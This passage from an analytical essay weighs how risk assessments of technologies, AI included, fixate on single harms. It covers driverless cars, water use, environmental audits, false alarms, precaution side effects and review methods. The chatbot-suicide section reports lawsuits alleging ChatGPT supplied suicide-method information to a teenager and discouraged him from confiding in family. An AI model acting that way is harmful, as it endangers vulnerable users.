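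So the half-million lives between the two futures should not be read as deaths caused by any delay that has actually occurred. Still, once cars are safer than the drivers they would replace, each year of delay leads to more deaths. Kalra added that a backlash against a crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and therefore thought the best policy lay between launching barely safer cars and waiting for near-perfect ones. The end of Cruise is a partial example, though Waymo kept expanding. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had worked on Google's driverless car and co-founded another robotics company, and stated that neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

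### Chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Megan Garcia had already sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son in 2024. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

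Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often chatbots cause deaths. Many families may never see the conversations, and a conversation before a death doesn't establish that the chatbot caused it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The number is alarming, but it counts people in distress who talked to ChatGPT, and the conversations may have helped some of them.

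According to the World Health Organization, about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate and the chatbot made no difference, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. A 1% change in their risk would add or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Either effect would be far larger than the number of deaths in these lawsuits, and nobody could detect it by counting those deaths.

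Trials show that a chatbot built for therapy can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are not being treated. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot. Ordinary chatbots have no such staff. The trial was also much too small to measure any effect on suicides.

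*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them reported that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so these accounts, like the lawsuits, can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

This evidence does not establish whether general-purpose chatbots increase or decrease suicides overall. A better estimate would require death or hospital records for large groups of people whose access to chatbots, or to particular safeguards, differed for reasons unrelated to their mental health.

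Deaths among minors may call for action whatever the total effect of chatbots is. The total effect compares having chatbots with not having them, but a company can also change its chatbot. If it can stop the chatbot from discussing suicide methods with a 14-year-old and still let the teenager talk about feeling desperate, most of the benefit remains. The total effect matters more for a drastic measure, such as banning minors from chatbots, because a ban would also remove whatever help some of them get.

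### Water

Estimates of the water used to produce a single AI answer vary widely. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had estimated that GPT-3, an older model, used half a litre for every 10 to 50 answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. Newer chips and models explain part of the gap. The 2023 estimate also includes the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, while Google's includes only the water its data centres use.

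Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small Oregon city, used 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021, according to records the city released after a legal fight with *The Oregonian*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. The US Geological Survey put the national public water supply at about 54 trillion litres in 2015. None of these figures shows whether a particular town will run short of water.

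| Scale | Data-centre water | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Dalles, 2021 | 1.3 billion litres | More than a quarter of the city's use |
| United States, 2023 | 66 billion litres | About 0.12% of the 2015 public supply |

These figures cover everything data centres do, and little of that was generative AI in 2021. The national figure also omits power stations, which consumed about 12 times as much water generating electricity for the data centres.

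Whether a data centre that uses a large share of a town's water causes a shortage depends on the town's supply and the time of year. Suppose a town can pump 10 million litres a day, and its residents use 6 million in winter and 9 million in a heatwave. A new data centre uses an average of 1 million litres a day, but needs 2 million in hot weather because it cools its machines by evaporating water. The town has plenty of water for most of the year but is a million litres a day short in the heatwave. The data centre uses about 0.0007% of the national public supply. A critic who extrapolated from this town to the country would exaggerate the problem, but a company that answered the town with the national percentage, though accurate, would not address the local shortage.

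The remedy can also shift the harm elsewhere. A data centre that cools with air instead of evaporation uses much less local water but usually needs more electricity, and the power station supplying it may use more water in another place. The change could still be worthwhile if the power station is beside a large river, even if total water use rises.

### Who bears the harm

Adding up harms and benefits hides who receives them. The residents of a dry town lose water while people worldwide get answers from the chatbot. The pedestrian the Cruise car dragged was not one of the people a safer car would spare, and those people will never know they benefited. The weighted sum from the opening section can partly account for this by giving more weight to harms that fall on children or people who are already badly off, but it can't account for the view that certain things should not be done to a person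 even when others gain more.

A good overall safety record does not remove responsibility for particular failures. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients is still liable for operating carelessly on the next one, and Waymo would still be responsible for repairing a fault it knows about. Cruise's failure to tell officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian would have been wrong even if its cars had been ten times safer than human drivers. Regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about these systems, so they have reason to punish concealment separately from the injury.

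But rights don't remove the need to count. People a driverless car might injure and people a drunk driver might injure both have a claim to safety, and a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars has to know how many are in each group. Separate counts for each type of road user can also reveal an unfair distribution that a total would hide. For example, Teoh and colleagues recorded three police-reportable Waymo crashes involving cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, though the margin of error was so wide that the true rate could have been far lower or several times higher. In Waymo's later, larger dataset, its cars had 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. If the first figure had held up, cyclists would have had a fair complaint even though the technology made the roads safer on average.

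## What past technology assessments got wrong

Dams, vaccines and chemicals have decades of records, while driverless cars have only a few years of crash data. Researchers have compared old environmental forecasts with what happened, and have searched for regulations against dangers that turned out not to exist. The researchers weren't looking for focalism, so their results are indirect evidence about it, but they help show whether institutions usually overstate the harms they assess.

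### Environmental forecasts and what happened

A 1969 US law requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. By the early 1990s, more than 40 countries had similar programmes, according to Ortolano and Shepherd's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (1995). Each statement forecasts the project's effects, so an auditor can later compare the forecasts with what happened.

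*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) reports an audit of 865 predictions from 28 projects in Britain. The auditors could check only 488 of them, mainly because data were missing or the wording was vague. They judged 383 of those 488 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of the predictions they could check but only 44% of the total.

An earlier American audit compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with the outcomes. Relatively few were wrong, but only 30% could be called close without qualification, and almost as many matched the outcomes mainly because they were vague. For example, a forecast that a road will have "some effect on wildlife" would be correct under almost any outcome.

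The Australian results were worse. R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found that predictions were less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. In Buckley's 1991 paper, accuracy averaged 33% where the damage turned out worse than predicted and 53% where it did not. The least accurate forecasts therefore tended to understate the damage, whereas assessors who were exaggerating a focal harm would be expected to overstate it.

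The people who wrote the statements had a reason to understate the harm. Ortolano and Shepherd explain that a project's sponsor often sees the assessment as a hurdle, because disclosing the impacts helps opponents. Many sponsors don't start one until they have chosen the project and its site. A low forecast may therefore reflect the sponsor's interests and be weak evidence of how people judge a harm they are thinking about.

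The sources disagree about how often assessors missed an impact altogether. The British auditors found only six unpredicted impacts, about one for every five projects, and the American audit also found few. Yet Ortolano and Shepherd write that unanticipated impacts occur often. The audits probably undercount omissions, because an auditor who starts from a statement's list of predictions can easily miss an effect that nobody listed or measured.

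Assessors also neglect harms that build up over many projects. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, issues permits for waterfront developments one at a time. A researcher designed a procedure that would have limited the developments' combined effect, but the Corps rejected it, partly to avoid intruding on local governments' control of land. Better judgment by individual assessors would not have fixed this omission, because its cause was institutional.

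Assessors can't learn from their mistakes unless someone measures the outcomes and tells them. Ahammed (2007), in *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, judged practice in three Australian states against 51 criteria. South Australia failed 39, Western Australia 28 and New South Wales 26. Regulators depended heavily on the companies for information, and monitoring results did little to improve later assessments. Monitoring can still be useful even when forecasts are poor. In preliminary results from six projects in Western Australia, managers responded to many impacts whether or not anyone had predicted them accurately.

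### The search for false alarms

Regulators can also restrict something that turns out to be harmless. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution. They received none they considered suitable, and in every case in the volume, authorities had a warning and failed to act on it.

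For the second volume, in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms themselves. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. As Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report, only four met their definition:

- **Swine flu:** the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population in 1976 against an epidemic that never came.
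- **Saccharin:** from 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener because officials believed it caused cancer in people.
- **Food irradiation:** American regulators were slow to allow a treatment that kills germs in food.
- **Southern corn leaf blight:** the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971, expecting a crop disease to return.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and is no reason to avoid justified precautions.

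That conclusion depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm, which comes from an earlier paper. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) counts a case as a false alarm only if authorities regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. A regulation based on suspicion is therefore not counted as mistaken without strong evidence of safety. If we count only the cases settled as real risks or false alarms, four of roughly 33 were false alarms, or 12% instead of 5%.

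More seriously for the question of focalism, the definition counts dangers that didn't exist but not real dangers that people exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The government research that found this damage also found no known harm to most forests. Someone who had expected acid rain to kill most of America's trees would have been badly wrong, but the case would still count as a real risk.

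The definition also excludes harm from alarms that officials rejected. Health agencies kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small 1998 study linked it to autism, so Hansen and Tickner classify the case as an unregulated alarm. But many British parents refused the vaccine. Measles spread around Swansea in 2012 and 2013, with more than 1,000 reported cases, many of them in children who had missed the vaccine.

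Nuclear power is a harder case. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decline in American reactor building began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although critics say that fear after the accident stopped it. Of 191 reactors under construction or planned, utilities had delayed 57 by September 1974 and deferred 122 by late 1975, largely because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. These earlier delays are a good reason not to blame the accident for the whole decline, but they don't show that the public judged the danger correctly.

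The review also cannot show that regulators miss more real dangers than they raise false alarms. The 88 alleged false alarms came from critics' writings, while the European Environment Agency's editors chose the missed warnings, so neither list is a random sample of regulatory decisions. The agency also had a position in the dispute. Its *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

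Acting on a warning can be sensible even if the warning turns out to be false. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts believed that every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the vaccine would be worth its price if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 7%.

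The officials made a worse mistake in choosing how to respond. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some members apparently rejected it privately because distribution would take too long. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and it caused about 400 extra cases (roughly one per 100,000 people) of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. Storing the vaccine would have prevented most of these cases.

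### Congress's office for wider assessments

The United States once had an agency whose job was to look beyond a single harm. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give early notice of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies. Its staff convened advisory panels of people with opposing interests and usually set out several policy options instead of recommending one. For instance, when they studied pipelines that move crushed coal in water, they compared the pipelines with trains and examined water supplies and the effect on railways as well as cost.

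The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports and cost about $22 million a year. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans won control on a promise to shrink the government. Critics complained that its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work, and some conservatives thought it was biased, especially after it published a sceptical paper on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. The closure is poor evidence about the quality of its work, since a budget vote doesn't test whether forecasts were accurate. The complaint about delay is more relevant to AI, because developers release new models every few months and a study that covers every effect may take more than a year.

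### Precautions that caused other harms

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the standard account of such side effects in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. The "target risk" is the one that a precaution is meant to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is one that the precaution increases. They sort the results by whether the new harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people:

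| | Same people | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: a dam stops small floods, so people build on the flood plain and a large flood destroys more | Risk transfer: a flood wall protects one town and sends the water to the next |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: evacuees escape radiation but die from the strain of moving | Risk transformation: closing reactors prevents accidents but raises heating bills elsewhere |

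When the US government built dams to control floods, planners neglected how residents would respond to feeling safer. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein note in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* that the government had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936, while average annual losses kept rising. In 1972, floods did more than $3 billion of damage in Pennsylvania, although the area had 66 dams. Some of the rise in losses would have happened anyway as the country grew richer.

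The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011 led to both outcomes in the table's bottom row. More than 150,000 people left their homes. About 50 frail patients died during or soon after the rushed evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes. Japanese authorities have since attributed about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to indirect effects of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and the stress of displacement. They have attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker who had lung cancer.

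The tsunami also destroyed homes and hospitals, so the evacuation did not cause all 2,300 of Fukushima's indirect deaths. In neighbouring Miyagi, the tsunami killed about six times as many people, but authorities counted only about 930 indirect deaths. This rough comparison suggests that the nuclear evacuation and its aftermath account for more than half of Fukushima's total. The evacuation also helped keep radiation deaths low, so comparing 2,300 deaths with one from radiation doesn't show that everybody should have stayed. Moving the people nearest the plant quickly, and frail patients more slowly with doctors and transport ready, would probably have saved lives.

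Japan also stopped its other reactors, and for almost two years from September 2013 none was running. Utilities bought fossil fuels to replace the lost power, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people used less heating because of the higher prices, and that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total was about 4,600, or more than 1,100 a year.

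This figure comes from a statistical model, and nobody can identify the people who died because they saved on heating. It also has to be weighed against any accidents the shutdown prevented. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the shutdown would have had to eliminate a roughly 11% annual chance of an accident that killed 10,000 people. That seems far too high for Japan's reactors, although a defender of the shutdown could add the cost of abandoned towns, or argue that regulators needed time to find out which reactors could survive an earthquake.

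RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. American doctors began using it in 1998. In July 1999 health officials suspended it after reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which part of the bowel slides into the next part, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Whether the vaccine's benefits outweighed that risk depended on where the children lived.

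In the United States, rotavirus killed a few dozen children a year, about one in 100,000, though it put tens of thousands in hospital. Worldwide, it killed around 440,000 a year, or roughly one child in 300. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved about 17 lives and caused one bowel blockage for every 10,000 children vaccinated. Even if every blockage had been fatal because no surgeon was available, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed.

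After the withdrawal, health ministries in poorer countries were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had rejected. The next two rotavirus vaccines reached the market from 2004, and companies had tested each on more than 60,000 infants to check for the same problem. Not every rotavirus death in the years between can be blamed on the withdrawal, because new vaccines often took a decade or more to reach poor countries and nobody had shown how well RotaShield worked there. American officials also had reason to look beyond the numbers of deaths and injuries, because a vaccine that injures healthy babies can make parents distrust all the others.

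Graham and Wiener recommend comparing the target and countervailing risks by their probability, their size, the number of people affected and how the harm is distributed, and looking for "risk-superior" options that reduce both. American regulators found one for nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds. Banning nitrites could have caused more botulism. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required less nitrite, together with vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of these cancer-causing compounds.

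The method is itself biased if analysts look only for bad side effects. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz made this criticism in 2002, pointing out that precautions often have unexpected benefits too. Unleaded petrol, for example, also allowed cars to emit less of several other pollutants, because lead damages catalytic converters.

### Harms that people underrated for decades

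The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, and in the 2010s it killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain. Builders had valued asbestos largely because it doesn't burn, so the fear of fire, a single vivid harm, helped spread a material whose own harm took much longer to appear.

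Officials assessing leaded petrol investigated a dramatic harm and missed a larger one. In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, some of them after violent hallucinations. Sales stopped in 1925 while a government committee examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. The committee found no clear lead poisoning and saw no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might reveal less obvious disease and asked for more research. The companies resumed sales, and for decades most of the research was their own.

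The committee had looked for poisoning severe enough to put a man in hospital. The greater damage was a small loss of intelligence in millions of children, which a short examination of adult workers couldn't detect. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead exposure, mainly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans then alive by an average of 2.6 points each, or about 824 million points in total. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

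A general pattern may explain both delays. The agency's editors observe that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and fall on somebody in particular, such as a factory owner who must pay for ventilation, while the harm from inaction is spread out and comes later. That pattern would lead institutions to underrate slow harms even if they overrated sudden ones.

Hindsight also makes these histories easy to misread. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who learned that an event had happened saw it as more inevitable and wrongly believed they would have foreseen it. A warning from 1898 looks decisive to a reader who knows about the cancers. To conclude that officials should have acted on it, that reader would first have to count the warnings that seemed just as credible at the time but proved unfounded.

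### Caution that scientists relaxed

The biologists who first combined DNA from different organisms worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer or other diseases. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health issued strict rules in 1976.

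Researchers then tested the feared harm and found that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments survived poorly in the human gut. They also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, although the virus itself infects mice easily. The institutes began to relax the rules in 1978, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

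Some of the scientists later called the episode an overreaction, while others thought the caution had won the public's trust and so protected the research. The rules delayed some experiments by a few years, which would have been a small loss if the danger had been real. The organisers also limited the agenda to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement possible in a few days, but it left two of the most contentious uses for others to deal with.

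### How far the record applies to AI

The environmental audits are probably most relevant to AI because developers prepare their own system cards, much as a dam's sponsor prepares its impact statement, and have a similar interest in approval. Buckley's results are a reason to expect self-assessments to understate harm. But a developer's safety team may be more independent than a dam builder's hired consultant. Impact statements also usually concern predictable damage, whereas frontier risk reports concern catastrophes that may never happen.

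Side effects are harder to trace in a general-purpose chatbot than in a dam or a vaccine. Anthropic's block on biology questions was meant to reduce the risk of an engineered epidemic (the target risk), but it also risked denying useful answers to doctors and researchers (the countervailing risk). Giving biomedical organisations access to a less restricted model is an attempt at what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior option, one that reduces both risks. Its success depends on how well the company can tell those organisations from an attacker.

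The main weakness in the comparison with recombinant DNA is that AI models change much faster. The laboratory strain that researchers tested in 1977 was still the one in use two years later, so evidence of its safety stayed relevant. An AI developer that relaxed its safeguards because of the laboratory trial with novices, however, would be relying on evidence about a different system.

A company can correct an AI model within days if it runs the model on its own computers, whereas asbestos remains in old buildings long after a ban. This makes it easier to impose a precaution early and loosen it later, provided somebody measures the precaution's drawbacks while it is in force.

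## Whether structured methods correct the error

Psychologists and regulators have devised procedures that could stop a reviewer from fixating on one harm. Defocusing exercises address giving one harm too much weight, checklists and benefit-risk tables address omissions, and methods such as Delphi surveys address inconsistent judgments. The test results are mixed and almost all come from outside AI. A procedure that corrects one mistake can also make another worse.

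### Defocusing after the football studies

The diary that made football fans' forecasts milder did the same for forecasts about an election. In *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, Hoerger, Quirk and colleagues (2010) asked 57 students before the 2004 US presidential election how happy they would be two weeks after it. Half first spent three minutes listing what they did on a typical weekday, then rated how long each activity took and how pleasant it was. Among the 37 supporters of John Kerry, who lost, those without the list expected their happiness to fall by 2.61 points on a nine-point scale, but it fell by 0.94. Those with the list expected a fall of 0.89 and reported one of 0.63, so their average error was 0.26 points, compared with 1.67 for those without it.

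It is less clear why the exercise works. Hoerger and colleagues describe experiments by Nick Sevdalis and Nigel Harvey in which solving anagrams also made forecasts less extreme, so a less extreme forecast doesn't show that anyone has weighed the other factors.

Concrete detail seems to help. Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007), in *Affective forecasting: Why can't people predict their emotions?*, compared a strong exercise, in which people thought through a day in the life of someone with HIV, with a weak one, in which they considered how other people would react. Only the strong exercise made forecasts less extreme. A line in a review template telling staff to keep the wider picture in mind is much closer to the weak exercise. Experience may not help much. In the same paper, people who failed a driving test overestimated how long they would be disappointed, and those who had failed before were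 no more accurate.

Defocusing was much less effective when the event was a disability. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001), in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, asked members of the public to rate life with paraplegia, a leg amputated below the knee, or partial blindness. To defocus participants, they had them consider how the condition would affect many areas of life. If participants had been exaggerating the harm because they thought only about the condition, this should have raised their ratings. Across three experiments and ten versions of the questionnaire, ratings rose significantly only once, and the increase was small.

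Walsh (2009), in *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*, plausibly suggests that the diary may not work for illness because an illness affects the rest of a person's week in a way that a football result doesn't. Someone who lists work, travel and evenings with friends while imagining paraplegia will think of how it interferes with each. A reviewer who listed everything that an epidemic would disrupt would have the same problem, so the diary seems poorly suited to the harms that dominate frontier safety frameworks.

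Walsh tried another exercise, in which people rated how multiple sclerosis would affect particular qualities, such as being sociable or independent, before they predicted its effect on their happiness. Their forecasts became less extreme, but only on a scale that measured change from their present state. Telling people how happy patients were also reduced the bias, and so did encouraging them to consider the whole range of patients' well-being. The information about patients' happiness had less effect when people also read a description of the illness, which is awkward for AI reviews because a safety team always has a detailed description of the danger. Reviewers could still check how badly earlier cases turned out before judging a harm with a long record, such as fraud, but they can't do this for an unprecedented catastrophe.

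Another remedy is to have people think about adaptation. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, asked 359 people to make trade-offs between helping patients in different states of health. Those who first thought about their own ability to adapt placed a higher value on saving people with paraplegia. The same exercise could help a reviewer judge lasting harms to living people, such as losing a job.

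All these exercises make forecasts milder, so a team that had judged a catastrophe correctly would underrate it after a successful one.

### Finding what a review left out

Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, is one way to produce such a list. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure. The team then pools the reasons and revises the plan. Treating the failure as a fact makes it easier to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

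Experiments give some support to the premortem, in which people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations of an event when they took it as certain. Gary Klein and two colleagues later had 178 people evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Neither experiment showed that the reasons people thought of were correct.

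A premortem could strengthen focalism. A team already worried about biological attacks may imagine mostly biological attacks, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In an experiment John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. To offset this, the team could run a second premortem on the opposite decision, imagining that the company withheld the model and that a year later everyone agrees this was a mistake.

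Checklists help people remember things that somebody already knows to be important. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. After eight hospitals introduced it, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

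A long checklist can also hide a decisive risk. Suppose reviewers rate 40 harms from 1 to 5, and an engineered epidemic scores 5 while everything else scores 1. The average is 1.1, which looks safe. Reviewers can avoid this without shortening the list if they sort it by expected loss and agree beforehand that one sufficiently bad entry will stop the release.

Checklists of harms leave out benefits, but drug regulators have to consider both. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fill in a table with rows for the condition a drug treats, other available treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. In each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions. They then explain their overall judgment in words, usually without calculating a total score.

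The FDA's decision on natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, predates this table but shows why the other rows matter. In February 2005, three months after the drug was approved, its makers suspended sales because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers estimated the risk at about one in 1,000. A reviewer who considered only the infection would have had no reason to bring the drug back, but the FDA allowed it back in 2006 under strict monitoring because it reduced relapses by about two-thirds and many patients had done badly on other treatments.

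*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI models that anyone can download. It sets out the benefits of releasing a model's weights before the risks. It names four kinds of benefit, including research and the spread of power beyond a few companies, but doesn't estimate their size. Tse, Galeev and colleagues left out systemic risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes those worse than proprietary release. This makes the comparison a little lopsided, because less concentrated markets count in favour of release while no systemic harm counts against it.

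The FDA also has much better evidence than AI developers do, because it approves a drug for a stated disease after trials with a comparison group. A benefits row for a general-purpose model would contain mostly guesses, though readers could at least see that they were guesses. There is little evidence on whether filling in such a table changes reviewers' decisions.

### Choosing the baseline

Some of the harm in a review would happen without the system. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a procedure for estimating marginal risk in 2024, in a paper on models with downloadable weights. It has six steps:

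1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk that remains.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses how much risk open models add to a baseline of existing tools, and it reaches different conclusions for two harms. It finds little added risk from using the models to find software flaws, partly because tools for this already existed and defenders could use the models too. It finds considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these easy to produce and the defences were weak. Models have since become far better at finding software flaws, so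 the first conclusion may no longer hold, and reviewers have to update the baseline as often as the models change.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. A company might compare its model with unaided people, the tools available in some past year, its own previous model or a competitor's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that by October 2025 at least six companies' safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

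Williams and colleagues doubt that companies could often establish this. A company would have to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and companies find it hard to measure those things even for their own models. Even if a company had perfect information, attackers might not know about the rival's model, might find it hard to switch to it, or might do more damage with both models than with either alone.

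Harm to ordinary users is a clearer case because it grows with the number of users. Suppose one company's unsafe chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 users. If a second company with 50 million users of its own drops its safeguards to match, its chatbot seriously harms 5,000 more people, and the first company's conduct does not reduce that number.

The brief also compares the companies to the owners of five asbestos mines who all fail to protect the same worker. If exposure at any two mines is enough to cause cancer, each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, though some courts would hold all of them liable. Similarly, each AI company could show that its own marginal risk was close to zero even though the companies together caused the harm, and the least careful company would then set the standard for everyone.

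The baseline can be unsafe even without a race between companies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It points out that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody formally certified. An AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts might be at least as fair as the officials it replaces and still be unfair, if the officials were unfair.

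A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would keep small increases in risk from disappearing at each comparison. It would be less useful for a single release decision because it includes risks that other companies have already created and this company can't remove. A careful reviewer would therefore report results against both baselines, using the fixed one to track total risk and the current one to choose between options.

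### Making separate judgments fit together

In a Delphi study, experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pooling of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Many of those studies used students and factual questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophes.

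The rounds bring experts closer to agreement on each question, but they don't make the answers to different questions consistent. The 24 separate estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected had this problem. Organisers could reduce it by also asking experts for the overlap and the total. Anonymity protects experts who disagree with their colleagues, but an expert who moves towards the average because they assume the others know something may still be joining an informational cascade.

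Multi-criteria analysis puts unlike effects on one scale. A team scores each option from 0 to 100 on every criterion, weights the criteria and adds up the weighted scores. The weights should depend on how much the options differ, so the team compares the change from the worst option to the best on each criterion and decides which change matters most. This addresses the focusing illusion, which may lead people to give "safety" a huge weight because safety is important, even when the options are almost equally safe.

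How a team divides the criteria can bring the bias back. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave a criterion more total weight when they saw it split into more detailed parts. Unpacking has a similar effect on probability judgments. A team with four rows for types of weapon and one for medicine would probably give weapons too much weight, even if it followed the procedure honestly.

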